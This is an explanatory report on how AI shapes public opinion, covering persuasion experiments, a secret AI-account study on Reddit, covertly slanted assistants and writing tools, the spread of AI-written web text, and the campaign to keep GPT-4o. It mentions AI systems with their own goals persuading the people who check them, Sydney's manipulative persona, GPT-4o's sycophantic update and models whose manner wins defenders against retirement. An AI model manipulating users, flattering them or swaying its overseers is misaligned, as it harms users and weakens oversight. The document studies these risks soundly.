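In the 2025 British study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure at about a third for the US election experiment. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that more than half of the effect on views about immigration lasted five weeks.

The experiments with debaters had the longest follow-up. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. That one short conversation with the AI still had some effect suggests that participants had not merely been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

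Persuasive effects that fade can still help a campaign, which needs them to last only until the vote and can time its messages for the final week. Fading is a greater obstacle to anyone who wants to change what a society takes for granted, because they would have to keep persuading the same people.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Someone whose view changes can award the other person a "delta". Over about four months, the researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder.

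Some of the accounts pretended to be people with relevant experience, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used AI to guess some posters' age, sex and politics from their earlier posts and tailor the arguments to them. A draft paper claimed that the comments were three to six times as persuasive as human comments, and that users never raised concerns that AI might have written them (iAfrica).

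The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules forbid undisclosed AI content. The moderators learned of the experiment only afterwards and said they would have refused permission. The researchers had falsely told the AI models that the users had given informed consent. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. The university stood by the approval but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would not be published (404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

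The evidence for the claim about human comments is also weak. Nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters. Many human comments on such a forum are quick remarks unlikely to earn a delta, so a high multiple may reflect differences in effort more than skill. A delta can mean that a comment seriously challenged a view without reversing it, and it does not show what the poster thought a month later. People who post there have also asked to have their minds changed, which few voters do.

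The experiment suggests that AI accounts can take part in a busy political forum for months without causing a public outcry. Unlike most laboratory chatbots, these accounts had to compete with people's replies for the poster's attention.

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

Researchers pay everyone in a survey experiment to receive the message, whereas a campaign has to find its own audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, fewer than 1 per cent sent the chatbot at least two messages.

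Even people who receive a message in daily life pay less attention to it than survey participants do. The same researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video advertisement's survey effect would remain outside a survey, and the median answer was 14 per cent. The researchers estimated that a chatbot could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary advertising. To be cautious, they assumed that the advertisement kept only 1 per cent of its survey effect, while the chatbot kept all of it. If the advertisement kept 14 per cent, it would win a vote for about $7, far less than the chatbot.

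The effect on a whole electorate is roughly

effect on each person reached × share of people reached × share of the effect that remains

Suppose a chatbot raises support for a proposal by 3 percentage points among the people it reaches, it reaches 5 per cent of voters, and 40 per cent of the effect remains on the day of the referendum. Overall support rises by 3 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.06 points, or 6,000 people among 10 million voters. If the chatbot reached half of all voters, support would rise by 0.6 points, or 60,000 people, which would be enough to reverse a defeat by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent.

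Opponents can also respond. If the other side reached the same half of the electorate with a chatbot that had a 2-point effect, and that effect simply subtracted from the first, the net change would fall from 0.6 points to 0.2. Most experiments don't measure this because each participant hears only one side. AI persuasion may therefore have the greatest effect in the most one-sided contests.

### A campaign's chatbot and an assistant that millions use

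If a candidate's campaign runs a persuasive chatbot, the people who direct and fund the campaign gain influence. Voters keep formal control over their votes, but their preferences now depend partly on the campaign's. Rival campaigns can buy similar tools, so the advantage goes to whoever has better models or reaches more people. The company that supplies the models may also gain influence, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their study of debaters, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for. It would have this influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

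A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, already has an audience. If its developer secretly slanted its answers, the developer would gain influence, and no opponent would be in the conversation to reply. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including some about baseball. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. One person with access to a system prompt can thus briefly change what many people read, though users noticed this clumsy attempt at once.

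A slant can also come from training data, and it would then still move voters' opinions, but in a direction nobody had chosen. The company would have influence over these effects once it knew about the slant and decided to leave it in place.

The best test of a secretly slanted assistant is a field experiment from summer 2026, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built an assistant with web search and other common features and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version raised its arguments only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

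After eight weeks, the slanted assistant had moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which was too small to distinguish from zero. On a broader three-question measure, the effect was tiny but statistically significant. In a different group, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment moved support by 21 points.

The assistant rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. The mentions were brief and had little effect on the people who saw them. Participants who had more conversations suited to the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those who had few, but their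 views changed no more.

Users of the slanted assistant were somewhat more likely to think that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A reputation for bias may weaken persuasion too. In an experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. People who had first read that it was biased against their party found it less persuasive.

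A small effect could still matter if enough people used the assistant. If half of all voters used a slanted assistant and the estimate of 1 point were right, the total would move by half a point. A campaign that held conversations with half the electorate would get a similar result, but no campaign can currently do that. The estimate is very uncertain, however, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

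### Doubts about mass persuasion

Sceptics can point to a long record of campaigns with disappointing results. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Many people avoid politics when they can, and those who raise it with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose opinions are hardest to change. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation.

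Studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger British study found a clear advantage for conversation, so the evidence that conversation helps is probably stronger.

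One reply is that a small percentage of conversations can still be a large number. If people had 100 million conversations with an assistant in a week, 0.01 per cent would be 10,000 requests for advice on how to vote. Those users would have raised the subject themselves, so the assistant would not need to find a way to bring it up. More people may ask for such advice as they come to rely on assistants, or as some grow emotionally attached to them.

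The field experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. Velez and colleagues told their assistant to be subtle and changed only its instructions, not its training. A company could make its assistant argue more forcefully or slant its answers on many subjects at once, but this would be easier to catch, because anyone can put the same questions to an assistant each week and compare the answers. Regular checks of this kind by outsiders are a real safeguard, but they would be less likely to catch a slant that appeared only for certain users. They would also miss influence that involves no political argument, such as a writing tool that nudges people towards one opinion as they type.

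Campaigns can also start conversations with voters instead of waiting for them to open a chatbot. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to hold conversations by text. Voters can ignore these messages, as most ignored the advertisement that offered them a dollar. But AI makes it cheap for campaigns to keep trying and to talk at length with everyone who answers.

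The sceptics' case is strongest for national elections between well-known candidates, where most people have made up their minds and both sides spend heavily. It is weaker for local ballot measures that few voters have thought about and nobody campaigns against, as the Massachusetts result suggests.

The difficulty of reaching an audience limits AI persuasion least where a few people make the decision and have to read what an AI system writes as part of their job. An official who reads an AI's case for a regulation, or an engineer who reads an agent's explanation of its own code, is already paying attention, and often nobody argues the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with goals of their own could persuade the people responsible for checking them. The experiments on voters did not test this, but such systems would already have those people's attention.

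## AI in everyday public writing

Most AI writing tools, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, aren't instructed to change people's minds. They finish a sentence in an email, tidy up a complaint to a bank or draft a company's announcement, and the writer sends or publishes the result under their own name. If millions of people take their wording from a few AI models, those models could affect how the public writes, and perhaps what it thinks, without anyone intending it.

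### How much public text AI writes

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in four kinds of document was written or substantially changed by AI, using data up to September 2024. The share rose steeply a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, then grew slowly or levelled off. It settled at about 24 per cent on the press-release service Newswire and about 16 per cent on PRNewswire, which larger companies tend to use. These are probably underestimates, because the method misses AI text that people have heavily edited.

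The spread of AI-generated text across the web as a whole has since sped up. Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before.

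AI's share of text is higher in new writing than in the web as a whole, because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive to examine newly published websites and classified about 35 per cent of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. According to Search Engine Journal, the search marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI had written most of the text in 49.9 per cent of new English-language articles in early 2026.

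Newspapers use less AI. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of it in 9.1 per cent of recent articles. Among papers with a circulation below 100,000, the average share was 8.5 per cent but the median was 2.9 per cent, so a minority of them account for much of the use. The study also compared older and newer articles by the same reporters. The articles written with AI had fewer specific details, vaguer references to time and loftier language, so readers may have lost some information as well as a familiar style.

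| Text | Date | Share written or edited by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | August 2024 | 17.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | Liang and colleagues |
| Press releases by United Nations country teams | third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | Liang and colleagues |
| American newspaper articles | 2025 | 9.1% | *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* |
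| Newly published websites | mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| All web pages | August 2026 | about 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on .com sites | August 2026 | 29.5% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on .gov sites | August 2026 | 5.8% | Visokay and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences, while the other studies counted whole articles, pages or websites, some of which contain only a little AI text.

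Some of this writing may give people more influence. In the complaints data, AI use was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees (19.9 per cent, compared with 17.4). Someone who finds formal English difficult can now send a bank a letter that reads like a lawyer's. Shin, Kim and Shin, who studied complaints to the same regulator in 2024, found that people who used AI were more likely to get relief from the company. That advantage may shrink if everyone's letters start to look alike.

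### How one estimate is made

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six groups by how well other sites link to them and sampled pages from each group. They ran every sampled page through Open Pangram, a language model trained to recognise AI writing. For pages in English, they added a second detector, which measures how predictable a text is to other language models.

Detectors flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. The researchers measured false flags on pages archived before 2022, when hardly any web text came from AI. Open Pangram flagged 4.5 per cent of the pages entirely in English, and almost all of those flags were wrong. In collections of text known to come from AI, it caught about 72.5 per cent of the English texts that were entirely AI-written.

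A simplified version of their correction needs only these two rates. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, the share that the detector flags is

flagged = 0.725*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*)

so *p* = (flagged − 0.045) ÷ (0.725 − 0.045). Suppose the detector flags 27 per cent of pages. The true share would then be 0.225 ÷ 0.68, or about 33 per cent. (The researchers' estimate for pages only in English is 32.8 per cent.) Their full model makes separate corrections for different languages, kinds of site and lengths of text.

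The result depends on the detector's error rates. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught 36 per cent of AI texts in a test that used output from 2023 models. On pages that mix English with another language, it wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of those from before 2022, apparently because of the site templates. People may also start to write more like AI, which would cause more false alarms than before 2022. The model allows for some change like this, but it is hard to check because researchers no longer have a supply of new web pages that they know humans wrote.

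A second study shows how much the results depend on such choices. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector on 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center. It found signs of AI on only 10 per cent of pages in July 2026, but on 35 per cent of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

Pew Research Center did not correct for AI pages its detector missed, but this alone is unlikely to explain the threefold difference between the two studies. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human pages, it would have to miss more than 70 per cent of AI pages for the studies to agree. The studies also drew the line between human and AI-edited text in different places, and Pew chose its cut-off to match the results of a commercial detector. The uncertainty is therefore much larger than the margin of error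 Visokay and colleagues give for all pages (22.9 to 24.4 per cent). Both studies still find rapid growth in AI text, and much less of it on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

Detectors are much less reliable as evidence about a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

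### Writing assistants that suggest opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first large experiment on whether a writing tool can change its user's opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to argue for one side and did not tell the participants.

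People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue in their posts that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Both shifts in opinion were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

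The participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5 per cent entirely from the assistant, so they were not just accepting whatever the assistant suggested. But few noticed the slant. Even among people whose views the assistant opposed, only 30 per cent said its suggestions were unbalanced.

The posts changed more than the writers' opinions did, so readers would have overestimated how many of the writers liked social media, or how many disliked it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how an AI system's help with a text may lead readers to misjudge the writer and the writer's views. AI-assisted letters could mislead a politician about constituents' views even if no constituent had changed their mind.

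Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, published two further experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes them:

- In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. An assistant that favoured the tests moved its users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of users who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.
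- In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks beforehand and then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Users of slanted assistants again moved towards the slant, while the control group did not move.

In the second experiment, the researchers also warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. A label saying that an assistant may be biased is therefore unlikely to protect its users much.

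Nobody knows exactly why this happens. People may adjust their beliefs to fit what they have written, infer their beliefs from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to remember. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using an opinionated assistant stopped searching their own memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ones it offered. Similarly, an AI's first draft can set the agenda for a regulation.

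These experiments probably overstate what ordinary assistants do. The researchers slanted the tools heavily and measured opinions soon after people finished writing. Jakesch and colleagues had to insert a hidden instruction just before each participant's latest sentence, because GPT-3 otherwise tended to follow the participant's own argument. An assistant without such instructions might mostly strengthen the opinion its user already holds. People also seldom write essays about fracking, just as users of the slanted assistant in the eight-week field experiment seldom discussed basic income. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that one biased model could sway a whole population. That would require the model to lean the same way for most of its users, on a subject that many of them write about.

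### ChatGPT's favourite words in human speech

Writing on the web has become more like AI writing in some ways. Bestvater and colleagues found that pages used about twice as many em dashes in 2026 as in early 2023. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.87 to 2.36 uses per 10,000 words. The use of words typical of AI, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", more than doubled, but most of that rise had happened by early 2024.

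AI may have written those pages itself. Speakers in an unscripted conversation can't paste in text, so Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for the same habits in podcasts (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). They have since extended the study to April 2026, and it now covers 824,634 episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation.

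In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44 per cent more episodes 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release than the researchers estimated it would have without ChatGPT. They based this estimate on a combination of other words that ChatGPT does not favour and whose use had followed a similar path before the release. Its use did not rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common, though the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

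"Delve" then fell below its predicted level. By that time, many people saw it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's later models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. Speakers can evidently drop a word once they associate it with AI, but they are less likely to avoid one they haven't noticed.

An experiment with 496 participants supports the idea that people pick up words directly from chatbots. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one synonym over another, such as "mug" rather than "cup". They then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes before describing new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

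Someone who says "mug" after talking to a chatbot has picked up a word but not an opinion. The podcasts and em dash counts show that AI affects style. The evidence that writing tools affect beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers chose the tools' slant. Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking might spread as unobtrusively as words do, but did not test this.

### Whether AI narrows the range of ideas

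AI text could make public discussion poorer, even without pushing it towards any particular view, if everyone's writing expressed the same few thoughts. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text and found support for only two. As AI text increased, websites became more alike in meaning and more cheerful. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), reports no statistically significant evidence that factual accuracy or variety of style declined, though this does not prove that they stayed the same.

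Websites could become more alike in meaning even if no individual writer had fewer ideas. AI makes it cheap for thousands of roofers and dog-walkers to publish pages about their services, and those pages would be similar whoever wrote them. Visokay and colleagues found that AI text was most common on poorly connected sites, many of which belong to small businesses, so these new pages may explain part of the result.

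Experiments with individual writers avoid that problem. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarises several. In one, the similarity of essays written with AI help depended on how varied the model's suggestions were. In another, AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, which fits the title of *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024). A reader who knew India only through such texts would learn less about it. Given the first result, developers could probably reduce this narrowing by making suggestions more varied.

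### The argument that ideas have needed human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues think changes like these could eventually remove a safeguard that people rarely notice, which is that every idea has so far depended on people to remember it and pass it on. They treat culture as a process of evolution in which ideas, customs and beliefs compete to spread. A good recipe spreads because it feeds people, but other ideas spread by frightening people, exploiting their weaknesses or forcing them to take part.

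This dependence has limited how much harm an idea could do, because an idea that destroyed everyone who held it could not last. If a sect teaches that farming is sinful and its members stop growing food, they will starve, leave or lose out to neighbours who farm, and the teaching will mostly disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this safeguard is weak, since ideologies have led people to commit genocide.

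AI systems can now do every part of spreading ideas that used to require people. They write texts, select which ones people see and pass on the contents. For example, 60 per cent of American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*. If AI did most of this work, an idea might spread because models reproduce it easily, even if it harmed or bored people. AI could also try out new variants of propaganda or conspiracy theories much faster than people can, leaving societies less time to learn to resist them.

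Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it online, and newspapers wrote about it. Those texts became training data for later models, which could then imitate Sydney. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting.

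Ordinary AI text can also enter the training data of later language models. Visokay and colleagues found a lot of it in Common Crawl, a main source of that data. Some researchers worry that models trained on other models' output will become less varied, and have hoped that fresh human language would prevent this. Yakura and colleagues found that people's own speech now carries traces of earlier models, which weakens that hope a little.

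### How much people still select

Sydney illustrates the loop through training data better than it illustrates an idea spreading without people. A model trained on text about Sydney can imitate it, as it can imitate Hamlet. But Sydney spread because users and journalists found it fascinating. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent the personality, so people still decide whether most users encounter it.

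Readers and editors also limit the spread of AI text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages in their best-connected group of sites, which includes Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5 per cent of pages in the least connected group. The best-connected sites hold about 4 per cent of all pages, but someone who followed links at random would spend about 30 per cent of their time there. AI text therefore probably makes up a smaller share of what people read than of what is online.

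Language also changes for reasons other than AI. Podcasters' use of "pandemic" and "vaccine", for example, surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. Printing and broadcasting changed language too, by spreading the habits of a few writers and speakers to large audiences, but they didn't make ideas independent of people. Yakura and colleagues compare chatbots to early broadcasting, because in both cases a few sources reach everyone. However, a sentence suggested by a writing assistant goes out under the user's name, whereas radio listeners knew that the words came from the radio.

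For now, the old safeguard also applies to AI systems. They run on power stations, chip factories and data centres that people operate, so an idea that ruined those people would eventually stop the machines that spread it. This protection would disappear only if AI also took over the physical work. The cultural argument therefore depends on the economic one.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a less drastic loss of influence to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing and reaches more people than before, while their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. People could similarly write more than ever with AI's help but have less say in which ideas spread. Neither Sydney nor "delve" is clear evidence of this. Clear evidence would be an idea that became common in AI-written text, and in the summaries people read, even though few people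 had chosen to write about it or pass it on.

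## The user campaign to keep GPT-4o

People can grow so fond of an AI model that they defend it against the company that made it. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT, but brought it back within days because users protested. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite even more protest. A well-liked AI system can thus become a source of power over public discourse, because its users put public pressure on its owner.

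### Withdrawal, return and retirement

GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company had wanted to simplify the choice of models for its 700 million weekly users, most of whom used only the default (The Verge, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

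Users filled chief executive Sam Altman's question-and-answer session on Reddit with complaints. One wrote that losing the model "feels like someone died". A day after the launch, Altman said that subscribers to the Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o, and that OpenAI would watch their usage when deciding how long to offer it (Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is Bringing Back 4o*). Subscribers had it back on 9 August, according to Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*.

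In late September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. In October Altman said that GPT-4o was harming some users, but promised that paying adults would keep it for now.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Its stated reasons were that newer models offered similar warmth and creative help and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI was also retiring the model because it found the potential for harm difficult to contain (republished by To Vima as *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model*). A California judge had recently combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, had breakdowns or, in at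 least one case, killed someone else.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that the 0.1 per cent is about 100,000 people; according to the *Journal*, it could be several hundred thousand. The figure is also a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because only those who paid at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. OpenAI set these conditions, so it had a good deal of influence over the figure it used to justify the retirement.

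### What the campaigners wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is the best study of the first protest. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from 381 accounts, between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post. They found emotional attachment in about 27 per cent and practical dependence in 13 per cent, including 6 per cent that expressed both. About 59 per cent of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories.

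Some people had named the model and thought of it as one particular companion. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Others had built their work around it, including someone who called it a partner in a creative business.

Lai also examined what turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 per cent, compared with 14.9). The share rose to 52 per cent in posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 such posts. Part of the anger was therefore about how OpenAI made the change, and a longer notice period might have reduced it.

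Wu followed the hashtag for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting was heaviest around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent mentioned the model's style or the quality of its answers, 28 per cent said nothing else was as good, and 11 per cent mentioned personalised help or a history of working with the model.

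Many campaigners wanted more than the model's return:

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour or switching models | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model or let people run it themselves | 4% |
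| Compensate users | 1% |

These percentages are provisional. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only how it classified the reasons, using one human reader and 200 posts. Both studies also sampled a campaign hashtag, which users who didn't mind moving to GPT-5 had no reason to use. The studies describe the campaigners well but can't show how many GPT-4o users felt the same way.

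### How a model's manner wins defenders

OpenAI's researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the ones people preferred, according to the *Journal*. Suppose someone writes that they had an awful day. One answer lists three ways to reduce stress, and the other begins with "That sounds exhausting." If most users prefer the second, training makes answers like it more common.

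People who feel understood by a model come back and tell it more about themselves. After some months they have habits, shared jokes and perhaps a name for it. If the company withdraws the model, they lose all of this, and some will protest. This can happen without the model wanting anything. Dog owners would likewise fight a ban on dogs, and their attachment arose because people kept breeding the friendly ones, without any planning by the dogs.

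*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders began to receive emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an update the next month made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns before the release, but others overruled them (Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*).

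One critic saw the campaign itself as evidence of the problem, because the model had catered to people so well that they resisted its retirement (VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*). This describes the mechanism well, but it is unfair as an argument against the campaigners, because treating any defence of a model as a symptom of using it dismisses everything its users say in its favour. Their claims need checking one by one. For example, many said that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to measure this and, as its title indicates, did not find that the difference lay in empathy.

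### Customers, attachment or revenue

Much of the protest looks like ordinary customers' anger at losing a favourite product. Products that were never trained to comfort people can provoke the same reaction. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, angry drinkers got the old one back in under three months. Willison quotes a ChatGPT user who relied on GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay and found GPT-5 worse at both. OpenAI also says it restored the model partly because subscribers needed time to move such work elsewhere. On this explanation, the users had the influence, and GPT-4o would have stayed withdrawn if they had been content with GPT-5.

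Attachment fits the grief and its persistence better than practical loss does. People can usually rebuild a way of working within a few months, yet a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures in October 2026, eight months after the retirement (量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026)). Training on users' preferences plausibly explains where the attachment came from, but there is no comparison to test this. A company could randomly give some users a warmer version of a model and others a cooler one, then see months later which group objected more to losing it.

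If training did produce the attachment, the users still influenced OpenAI's decision, but so did the people who chose the training method, much as an advertiser does through the wishes a campaign creates. In this case, OpenAI had helped to create a public that opposed what it later wanted to do. GPT-4o's manner was a cause of the outcome, but there is no sign that the model had a goal of its own in the matter, so it had no influence in the counterfactual sense.

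OpenAI may also have been protecting its revenue. The headline of Ticong (2025) is *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, and only paying users got the model back. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and the company set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. By February little money was at stake. If 100,000 people each paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would lose $2 million a month, which is not much for a company valued at about $500 billion. If this explanation is right, users had influence only in proportion to what they could stop paying. But the restriction to subscribers is weak evidence for it, because a company that only wanted to limit the cost of running an old model would have done the same.

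The three explanations are compatible. Attachment probably explains most of the campaign's intensity, and revenue probably explains which users OpenAI listened to and when it stopped listening. The growing number of lawsuits gave the company another reason to stop.

The campaigners may have had more lasting influence over GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI retired the model but says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The newer models kept some of the manner that GPT-4o's defenders liked. But in October 2025 OpenAI also added a section to its published rules for model behaviour that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*).

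### Who could reverse the decision

OpenAI was able to withdraw GPT-4o, restore it and withdraw it again, each time within days or weeks. The campaign delayed the retirement by 190 days but could not prevent it. This is somewhat reassuring, because people at the company could still, in practice, remove a system they thought was harming some users. But the delay left those users exposed to it for another six months. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), on reactions to the first withdrawal, considers why companies might keep such models for longer than is technically best.

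The users could not reverse the removal themselves. After 13 February, ChatGPT continued their old conversations with newer models. Some people tried to rebuild their companion through the API, which lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own programs. But the version ChatGPT had been using left the API on 17 February, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and Wu notes that the company never offered a permanent copy of it. Only older versions remained, and OpenAI will shut down the last of those on 14 January 2027, though it may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity after that.

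The campaigners' demands have shrunk accordingly. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, or at least to promise not to delete them. Anthropic made such a promise about its own public models in November 2025. If OpenAI keeps the weights in storage, it can still decide later whether to publish them. Publishing them would give users lasting control over their companion, but OpenAI could not recall the copies if the model turned out to do more harm than anyone had thought.

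### If a model asked for help or more people depended on it

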